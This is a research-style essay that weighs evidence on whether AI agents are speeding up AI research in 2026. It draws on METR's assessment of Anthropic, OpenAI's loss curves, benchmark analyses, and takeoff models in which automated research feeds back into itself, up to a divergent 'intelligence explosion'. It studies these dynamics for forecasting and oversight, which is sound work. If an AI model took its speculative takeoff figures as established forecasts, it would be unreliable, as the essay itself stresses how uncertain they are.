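Even the one-third figure is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. The two sources probably define these categories differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't change σ, but a ratio that shifted over the years could change it a lot.

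There is also reason to distrust the raw-computing version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have left σ about the same, but σ fell sharply. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, which seems right given the data.

The underlying disagreement is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Forethought's report argues that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. This holds if an experiment of a given size stays informative. If experiments have to stay close in size to the frontier models, better algorithms don't help, because they increase the effective size of the experiment and the frontier model in the same proportion. Better extrapolation from small experiments would help in either case. OpenAI predicted some properties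 of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, although predicting whether a new method will still work at large scale is much harder.

Small differences in σ below 1 have large effects. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with a σ of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. With the same formula and equal weights on labour and computing, a σ of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2. The margins of error in Whitfill and Wu's analysis are far too wide to distinguish these cases.

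Randomly assigning research budgets, which Ho and Whitfill also propose, could help. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of people in such experiments to save money. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Managers could easily be wrong, but their answers would bear on the question directly, whereas wage data require a chain of assumptions.

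### Testing effort against elapsed time

To test whether effort matters, Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the Stockfish data twice, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at 0, so that testing had no influence on progress. They rejected the version with λ = 0, which includes the time-indexed law, with a p-value of about 0.004.

Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions to the first 80 percent of the Stockfish record and compared how well each predicted the rest. The later data were about 16 times as likely under the version in which effort matters. They call this only a slight advantage and think a change in the model could overturn it. Developers may also have run more tests when they saw promising ideas, which could bias the result in either direction. The researchers looked for an outside cause of changes in testing that would avoid this problem but didn't find a convincing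 one.

The same test was inconclusive for productivity in the whole US economy, using data from Bloom and colleagues. The p-value was 0.13, so the data couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. Productivity and research effort had risen so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data were equivalent to about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the data are also compatible with progress in full proportion to effort and aren't evidence for a time trend.

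None of these studies tests whether elapsed time alone explains progress in AI better than research effort does. For vision and the other three fields with a single growth rate, the prior allowed only positive values of λ, so those estimates rest on the assumption that effort matters. Eth and Davidson define r in terms of cumulative effort and defend the choice partly with experience curves for products such as transistors and solar panels. Those curves would look much the same if elapsed time drove the improvement.

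Comparing the five software fields gives a little more evidence. They rank in the same order by growth in efficiency as by growth in research effort, with computer vision fastest on both measures and linear programming slowest. We would expect this pattern if progress depended on effort rather than only on elapsed time. But five fields is a tiny sample, the measures of effort differ, and researchers tend to move into fields that are already improving quickly.

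The Stockfish estimates are also evidence against the simplest cumulative law, in which λ is 1. With λ at 0.39, ten times as much testing would at first speed up progress by a factor of about 2.5 (95 percent range roughly 1.7 to 3.5). The true effect could be larger, because random errors in measuring effort tend to bias the estimate of λ towards zero. If AI research responds to effort as Stockfish did, a sudden increase in effort would speed it up noticeably, but by a much smaller factor.

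## AI laboratories whose research effort has surged

Telling whether algorithmic progress follows elapsed time or cumulative research effort requires a sudden change in effort, and the leading AI laboratories may recently have produced one. During 2026 they handed a growing part of their research to AI agents, while their staff and computing also kept growing. If progress follows elapsed time, their models should have kept improving at the old rate, but if it follows cumulative effort, the models should soon have started to improve faster.

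Laboratories got more AI labour because their models had improved, so the increase was not randomly assigned. Faster progress supports the cumulative law only if the extra labour came before it.

### How much work the agents do

Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much finished code into the shared codebase per day as they did before AI, according to METR's *Notes*. The amount of merged code is a rather poor measure of research because it mostly reflects engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a leading model into research and engineering, and counts writing code and overseeing training as engineering.

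Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that coding agents alone would make an Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive, although others at METR disagree with those assumptions. As a rough illustration, suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments. If they needed the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double their output of both, because it would free only half the day. An eightfold increase in code is far more than that, so either extra code can partly replace other work or much of the new code has little value. In the first case, a simple formula that gives code and other work equal weight puts the gain at the square root of 8, or about 2.8. One reply to Kwa defends the second explanation, arguing that a team can now try out many more product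 ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to coding assistance is good evidence that agents spread quickly through the company, but it doesn't measure how much they accomplished. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, the agents took a tenth of the computing that would otherwise have run experiments, and total research computing didn't change.

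Growth in spending probably overstates growth in research effort too. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reads an OpenAI chart as showing that AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. But in the speedrun experiments, later dollars spent on the same agent bought much less than the first ones.

The highest estimates come from asking the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic staff informally say internal models multiply their work about 12-fold. There are good reasons to discount this figure. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey, from the company's February risk report, and found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk from automated research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and oddly framed, and METR's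 own research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative.

A randomised trial would be more convincing, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its own trial of coding tools as no longer reliable. Some developers in such a trial have to work without AI, and those who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse.

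It seems safe to conclude that research labour rose well above its trend. It is much less clear whether it rose 2-fold or 12-fold, and the difference affects what each law predicts.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether progress sped up comes from an outside investigation by METR. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use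 of their models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

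When METR added models from other developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The difference is considerable, since 1.9 is nearly a doubling and 1.4 is well short of that.

The shape of the change is also uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored much higher than earlier Claude models. A single unusually large model would produce a one-time jump in the scores, whereas a lasting increase in research effort should make the line steeper. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the public models alone could support a one-time jump, but that the internal models METR added rule out a jump with no change in slope. dprkay redrew the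 chart with a jump at Mythos and still needed a steeper slope afterwards, though a smaller one than METR's.

| Analysis of Anthropic's progress | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR, main AECI estimate | 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×) |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, with other developers' models | 1.4× |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63× |
| dprkay, with the change in slope ten weeks after an early Mythos model | 1.69× |

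All of these figures are above 1, but the lowest only slightly. They also describe tasks with clear answers, where models are easiest to train and grade. dprkay adds that people design new benchmarks in response to current models, which may push any index built from those benchmarks towards a straight line and hide the true shape of the trend.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the explanation (summarised in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. The measured acceleration begins in October 2025, so AI labour may be keeping progress fast now without having started the acceleration.

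Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several plausible interpretations. Some Anthropic staff gave explanations other than AI. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one of whom called it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it wasn't AI.

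There is still some reason to trust METR's judgement. Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Anthropic's private estimate was close to METR's. The company reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company considered more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

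### How much labour a doubling would take

If AI caused the acceleration, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than 2. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons that if training computation keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to account for all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would then need to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

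The industry-wide figures given earlier give a similar answer. Computation added 0.27 units of capability a year and algorithms added 0.30, for a total of 0.57. If the total doubles to 1.14 while computation still adds 0.27, algorithms must add 0.87, which is 2.9 times as much as before. If AI caused only 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the algorithmic contribution about 2.5-fold.

Research effort also depends on computing for experiments, not just labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so if computing stays on its old trend, multiplying research effort by 2 or 3 requires multiplying labour by 4 or 9. The required increase then grows over time, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra estimates that it is roughly 10-fold after several months of acceleration.

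Under a cumulative law, algorithms can keep improving at twice the old pace only if the running total of effort grows at twice its old rate, and yearly effort soon has to do the same. The table uses the growth rates quoted earlier for computing (1.3 a year) and staff (0.85 a year), weighted equally, so effort normally grows at about 1.08 a year. It assumes that λ is 1 and that computing for experiments stays on trend.

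| Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour gain needed at the start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2.3× | 2.9× | 3.9× | 6.6× |
| 2× | 4× | 6.9× | 12× | 34× |
| 2.5× | 6.3× | 14× | 31× | About 160× |

The 12-fold gain that staff report could therefore have kept algorithmic progress at twice its old pace for about six months, or at 1.5 times for more than a year, but it is far too small to have sustained 2.5 times the old pace for a full year. So if progress follows cumulative effort and METR's central estimate is right, AI labour probably did not drive the whole year's acceleration. That fits METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Alternatively, the difficulty of finding further gains may be rising more slowly than this version of the law assumes, as METR saw in the later NanoGPT speedrun.

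Kwa's lower bound of 2 is too small even for the first row. The evidence on labour and the evidence on progress are consistent only if the true gain was near the upper end of the range, where the evidence is weakest. Cotra's 10-fold estimate can't settle this, because Cotra derived it from the acceleration by assuming that research effort drives progress. The staff reports are separate evidence, but people excited about a new tool may easily overestimate how much it helps them.

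### OpenAI's falling loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested how well 13 base models (models that have been through pretraining only) predicted a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell by 0.12 in the nine months after February 2026, compared with 0.07 in the previous three years.

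The factor of 7 depends on where the trend lines are drawn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. Even a factor of 4 would be striking. In an ordinary scaling law, loss falls towards a floor, so each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers it by less than the one before. If the reducible part of the loss is 0.50 and each tenfold increase shrinks it by a tenth, the first removes 0.05 and the second 0.045. Steady growth in effective compute should therefore make the curve flatten over time, but this curve got steeper.

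A company that suddenly trains much larger models will see its models' loss fall faster, even if its methods stay the same. Without knowing the size of each training run, we can't work out how much of the fall came from better algorithms.

There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it used little test data. That data was also OpenAI's own code, so newer models could have gained by training on more code like it.

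Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more capable during those years, mostly through post-training, so anyone who judged their progress by pretraining loss alone would have seen almost none.

### Why capability scores did not bend with it

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was still falling. The two companies tested their models on different data, so their curves can't be compared point by point.

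Capability scores did not bend upward when the trend in OpenAI's loss changed, as they should have if a surge in AI labour improved everything at once. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, broke from its trend at that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used the MCI to assess public models.

METR proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use additional output, for example by working through a problem at length before answering. Both indices let models write as much as is useful, so better use of output can raise scores even when the base model hardly changes. Techkoll says METR thinks the balance between improving the base model and improving its use of output has shifted over time at OpenAI. Perhaps the company mainly improved one before 2026 and the other afterwards,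 so the total rose at a steady rate. METR offers this as a hypothesis, and it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its full reports.

Pretraining loss and capability have diverged in at least one clear case. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two models had almost equal pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage.

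If algorithmic progress follows cumulative research effort, a surge in effort should speed up progress overall. But OpenAI's capability scores show no break, and the indices show only a change in which kind of progress was fastest. The company might have moved effort from post-training back to pretraining, in which case the steep fall in loss would reflect its priorities and be very weak evidence about its total effort.

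### Reinforcement learning, a backlog and more chips

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks that reinforcement learning explains Anthropic's acceleration as well. In a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (opened in 2024), the blogger looks at each company's best ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then, but it doubled in late 2025. Each company's rate doubled only once, at a different time, and whichever company had just sped up pulled ahead. The rate at the industry's leading edge never doubled twice, to four times its original level.

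Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling should have a different cause, when large-scale reinforcement learning could have reached Anthropic later. OpenAI's case shows that a laboratory's pace can double without a surge in AI labour, so Anthropic's doubling is much weaker evidence of one. OpenAI's earlier doubling might also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers, since the trend for those developers already contained it.

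The main difficulty with this explanation is timing. Anthropic had released a model that reasons before answering by February 2025, so if this explanation is right, the method arrived well before its effect and only its large-scale use came late. Reinforcement learning also can't explain a faster fall in pretraining loss, and its contribution to capability may have to slow. A company that uses little of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that share very quickly, but dprkay suspects the share is now so high that it may be impossible to double again. If progress at Anthropic stays fast for another year, a one-time switch to reinforcement learning will become a less convincing explanation.

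*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, researchers made discoveries at an ordinary pace, and OpenAI released the results together in a few larger training runs, helped by previously unused computing power. gw guesses that five or six months passed between Spud and the later GPT-6.2 models, which would be enough time for a major training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three or four months.

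The arithmetic makes gw's account plausible. OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the roughly four years of the record. That is about double the early rate and a third of the recent one, so much of the apparent sevenfold acceleration could come from when finished models appeared. The account also fits Anthropic's smaller bend, because Anthropic had no comparable flat period to make up for. gw calls it the null hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

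If gw is right, OpenAI's record is poor evidence about whether progress follows elapsed time or cumulative research effort. The research effort of 2024 and 2025 would have produced its gains gradually, but they would all appear on the chart in 2026. Release dates can be badly misleading over nine months, though they are acceptable for measuring a trend over a decade.

More computing for experiments might also have sped up research. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but a company could keep its training runs on trend while giving its researchers many more chips to test ideas. Companies could have afforded the extra chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Staff numbers were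 also growing quickly, according to Tadepalli's figures. Anthropic has not published how much of its computing goes to experiments.

Extra chips and extra staff could explain a speed-up instead of AI labour, but neither explanation would contradict the cumulative law, because chips, staff and AI labour all add to research effort. If Anthropic sped up because it doubled its experiments, effort still drove progress, and only the estimate of AI's contribution would be wrong. Reinforcement learning and the backlog are more of a problem for the law, because they could produce the same breaks without an unusual rise in effort.

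### Benchmarks and public discoveries

Both laboratory records are short. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) covers the whole industry over a longer period. It uses four measures: the ECI; an index of mathematics tests; an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems; and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

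Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To test them, it fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The single straight line, which corresponds to a constant rate of progress, was clearly outperformed on three of the four measures. A pair of lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the results don't distinguish a sudden break from a gradual speed-up.

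WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't prepared them for. The data also covered only one year before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

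This is fairly strong evidence against a constant yearly rate of improvement in capability, but much weaker evidence that progress follows cumulative research effort. The acceleration came in 2024 with a new method, well before laboratories had much AI labour, and coincided with a big increase in the computation models use while answering. If that extra computation explains the faster gains, algorithmic efficiency could still follow elapsed time.

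In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for faster progress outside the laboratories. *How much has discovery accelerated?* examines public records of discoveries in several fields for a change in slope, and highlights January 2026 as a date when AI's effects might have become visible. It counts every discovery, whether or not AI contributed, which avoids having to assign credit.

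METR found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while optimisations, such as rewriting an algorithm to run faster, showed no dramatic change. Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply* quotes these conclusions, along with METR's warning that laboratories may be making discoveries they don't disclose. AI agents collected and analysed all the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain. The study stopped in August, so it doesn't cover any mathematical results from the autumn.

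The steady pace of optimisations, the category closest to algorithmic efficiency, slightly favours the time-indexed law. The evidence is weak because public contributors don't have the same models as researchers inside the laboratories, or anything close to their budgets, so the surge in AI labour may not have reached them by August. Elapsed time also can't easily explain a sharp rise in one field and almost none in another, since the same amount of time passed in both. More likely, agents could do most of the work of finding vulnerabilities but only part of the work of inventing a better algorithm.

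### How much of the time-indexed law is left

The record doesn't fit a constant annual percentage improvement in each laboratory's models. OpenAI's capabilities departed from their earlier trend in 2024, Anthropic's did so in 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss did so in 2026. A defender of constant improvement could attribute these breaks to ordinary noise around a steady long-run trend. If algorithmic progress is as erratic as progress in Farmer and Lafond's fastest-improving technologies, its pace would double by chance in about one year in ten, and Anthropic's 2025 break would be unremarkable on its own.

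The defender also has to explain why METR's investigators expected little acceleration but ended up attributing most of it to AI. They could be wrong, and the public can't see their reasons. But their judgement deserves more weight than a fit to the public scores, because they saw internal figures, including training computation, that outsiders have to guess. On balance, the evidence from 2026 favours the view that additional research effort speeds up progress, and it makes a parallelisation exponent of exactly 0 less believable than the older data did.

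It doesn't give a value for that exponent. With equal weights on labour and computing, a 10-fold gain in labour raises research effort about 3.2-fold. If algorithmic progress then became 2.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.8 before allowing for diminishing returns. If it became only 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.35, close to the estimate for Stockfish. METR's range for Anthropic includes both. Cotra defines the 10-fold gain as researchers living through ten days for every day outside, so it already excludes the work that a larger team would waste on duplication. Measuring labour by the number of agents or tokens would give a lower λ for the same progress.

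Laboratories could reduce this uncertainty without revealing their methods. Every few months, a company could train a small model and a medium-sized one with its latest recipe on a fixed computing budget, and publish only the change in loss and test scores. This would remove the effects of larger training runs and of release dates. Combined with data on staff numbers, computing used for experiments and hours of human work replaced by AI, the results would show whether efficiency began to rise faster before or after the agents arrived.

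## Models of takeoff speed under each law

Suppose a laboratory's research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. AI systems then take over all of its research, and its research effort rises tenfold overnight. How quickly its algorithms improve after that depends on which law holds. Under a cumulative law, it also depends on whether better algorithms raise research effort further, since the AI researchers run on those algorithms.

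To keep the arithmetic simple, let b and λ both be 1. Each doubling of cumulative effort then doubles efficiency, and duplication wastes no effort. The return to research, r, is also 1, the value Cunningham and colleagues use. Let t be the years since the jump, when efficiency (A) and cumulative effort (X) both equal 1.

### One jump in effort

Under the time-indexed law, the jump in staff does not change the rate of progress. Efficiency grows as 3^t, with t in years, so a tenfold gain still takes 2.1 years.

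Under the cumulative law, the laboratory was adding to X at a rate of about 1.1 a year just before the jump, and it now adds about 11 a year. If effort stays at the new level,

A = 1 + 11t

A tenfold gain now takes about 0.8 years, and efficiency rises 12-fold in the first year instead of threefold. But percentage growth slows from the first day, because the laboratory is adding effort at a constant rate to a growing total. By the time cumulative effort and efficiency have both risen tenfold, growth is back at its old rate. After about 3.3 years, efficiency has risen about 37-fold, the same gain the laboratory would have made if effort had kept tripling every year with no jump. From then on, efficiency would be higher on the old path.

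If effort kept tripling every year after the jump, the laboratory would permanently stay about 2.1 years ahead. But the extra people and chips would have to come from outside, as they do now. Researchers use takeoff models to study whether the improving AI could supply the extra effort instead.

### Effort that grows with efficiency

A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. Suppose that after the jump research effort grows as some power φ of efficiency, so the laboratory adds 11 · A^φ to X each year. Under the cumulative law, A equals X^b, which makes effort proportional to X raised to the power bφ. Calling that product m,

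dX/dt = 11 · X^m

Dividing both sides by X gives

growth rate of X = 11 · X^(m−1)

If m is above 1, the percentage growth rate of cumulative effort, X, increases as X rises. If m is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if m is exactly 1, it stays constant. Each doubling of X requires twice as much work as the last one, but it also multiplies the rate of effort by 2^m. When m is 1.2, the rate of effort rises 2.3-fold, so the next doubling takes 13 percent less time. When m is 0.8, it rises only 1.7-fold, so the next doubling takes 15 percent longer.

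For m other than 1, the solution is

X^(1−m) = 1 + 11 · (1 − m) · t

When m is 1.2, the right side reaches zero after about 5.5 months, at which point X is infinite.

| Case | Time to a tenfold gain | Gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Time-indexed law | 2.1 years | 3-fold |
| Cumulative law, effort flat after the jump | 10 months | 12-fold |
| Cumulative law, effort tripling yearly after the jump | 7 months | 21-fold |
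| Feedback, m = 0.8 | 3.2 months | About 330-fold |
| Feedback, m = 1 | 2.5 months | 59,000-fold |
| Feedback, m = 1.2 | 2.0 months | Diverges after 5.5 months |

A laboratory could have an extremely fast year even with m below 1, so the common name for this case, a "fizzle", is misleading here. A 330-fold gain is more than five years of progress at the old rate. At the end of that year, the algorithms are still improving about three times as fast as before automation, and growth doesn't fall back to its old rate for about four years. The condition m > 1 determines only whether progress keeps accelerating.

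Much of that speed comes from the initial jump. Without it, progress in the feedback cases takes ten times as long. If m is 1.2, the curve diverges after 4.6 years. If m is 0.8, the first year brings only a 2.7-fold gain, a little less than the old trend.

The parallelisation exponent λ has a similar effect on speed. For any λ above zero, progress accelerates when φr exceeds 1, so m is φr, which equals φ in this example because r is 1. If λ and β are both 0.4, close to the estimates for Stockfish, r is still 1, but the tenfold jump speeds up progress only 2.5-fold. With m at 1.2, the curve then takes 4.5 years to diverge instead of 5.5 months. The first-year gain is 23-fold with m at 1.2 and 12-fold with m at 0.8.

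φ is hard to estimate. If labour and computing count equally towards research effort, computing stays fixed, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, then φ is 0.5 and r would have to exceed 2. Better algorithms also make each AI researcher more capable, which raises φ. Tadepalli shows that a model of this type needs AI systems to become both more capable and cheaper to run. If they become only more capable, their number stays fixed, and that can't sustain exponential growth. If they become only cheaper, people still have to do the tasks that AI can't, which limits growth.

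### What it means when the curve reaches infinity

With m at 1.2, the formula gives a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency after 4.1 months, a millionfold gain after 5.1, and an infinite gain after 5.5, which nobody expects a laboratory to achieve. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compares such results to singularities in physics, which mark where a model must break down and some neglected effect must take over. The formula can still describe the months before that point well.

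The formula ignores the ceiling on efficiency, since no algorithm can train a capable model with almost no computation. It also treats the feedback as instantaneous, as if each discovery immediately improved the AI systems looking for the next one, when a laboratory first has to train or update a model. Ord calls the time taken by one round of this loop the *generation time*, and proves that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. For example, infinitely many rounds fit into two years if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, but they don't fit into any finite period if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

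That result also means that a laboratory cannot tell whether the curve would ever diverge just by measuring m over the range it has observed. Even if m is above 1 there, divergence depends on how the loop behaves far outside that range.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated a software-only takeoff for Forethought in 2025. They start from AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much cognitive labour, but they expect progress to speed up by far less. The simplest version of their model gives labour and computing equal weight and assumes that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. In that version, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress 2.8-fold, thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold,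 and the two together speed it up about 15-fold.

Surveys of AI researchers suggested gains of 10-fold to 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious range, from 2-fold to 32-fold with a median of 8-fold, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easier discoveries. Their equivalent of m ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They start from the estimate of r for computer vision and make several upward and downward adjustments, some of which are close to guesses.

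Davidson and Houlden also add a ceiling, so their m falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when no further improvement is possible. They estimate the ceiling by comparing AI training with human learning. They think the first fully automated researchers might need 100 to a million times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Human learning could itself be much more efficient, since people learn from small amounts of badly organised information. They therefore put the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point, but say they are less sure of this than of any other part of the model.

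With their median values, each doubling at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, compared with 13 percent in the worked example, although m is 1.2 in both. The reduction is smaller because they allow for duplicated work and scarce computing. With this slower acceleration, the ceiling brings m below 1 before progress has sped up very much.

| Amount of AI progress | Probability that it takes a year or less | Probability that it takes four months or less |
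|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

A year of progress here includes the contribution from recent growth in computing, which they put at half the total. Achieving three years of progress through software alone therefore requires about six years' worth of software progress. By that standard, the worked example with m at 0.8 falls slightly short of the first row and the example with m at 1 easily passes it, but neither reaches the second row.

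The smallest initial speed-up in the simulations is twofold, whereas the time-indexed law implies none, so the 60 percent probability assumes that effort matters. Someone who gives the time-indexed law a one-in-four chance would lower it to about 45 percent. However, the simulations leave out the chips that real companies would probably keep buying during a takeoff.

Chan and colleagues give a similar estimate. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed AI progress down, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. Many things could slow progress down, however, and they discuss several of them.

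### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether current AI already meets the condition for acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which a 2.7-fold increase in training computation raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. If more efficient algorithms raise the score in the same way, gaining one point takes roughly a 15 percent increase in efficiency. When r is 1, that increase requires about 15 percent more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by at least 15 percent.

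The available evidence suggests a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. In the worked example, this makes m about 0.6. That is too low for continued acceleration, but a tenfold jump in effort would still give a gain of nearly 70-fold in the first year.

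The 9 percent figure could be too high, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It also measures only their own productivity, whereas research effort includes computing for experiments. If labour and computing count equally, a fourfold gain in labour alone only doubles research effort, so effort rises by about 4 percent per point instead of 9.

But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would average 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the value has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

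The threshold is equally uncertain, because it is inversely proportional to r. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year while effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which current AI may already exceed. Comparing 15 and 9 percent helps organise the evidence, but it isn't enough to determine whether the laboratories have passed the threshold.

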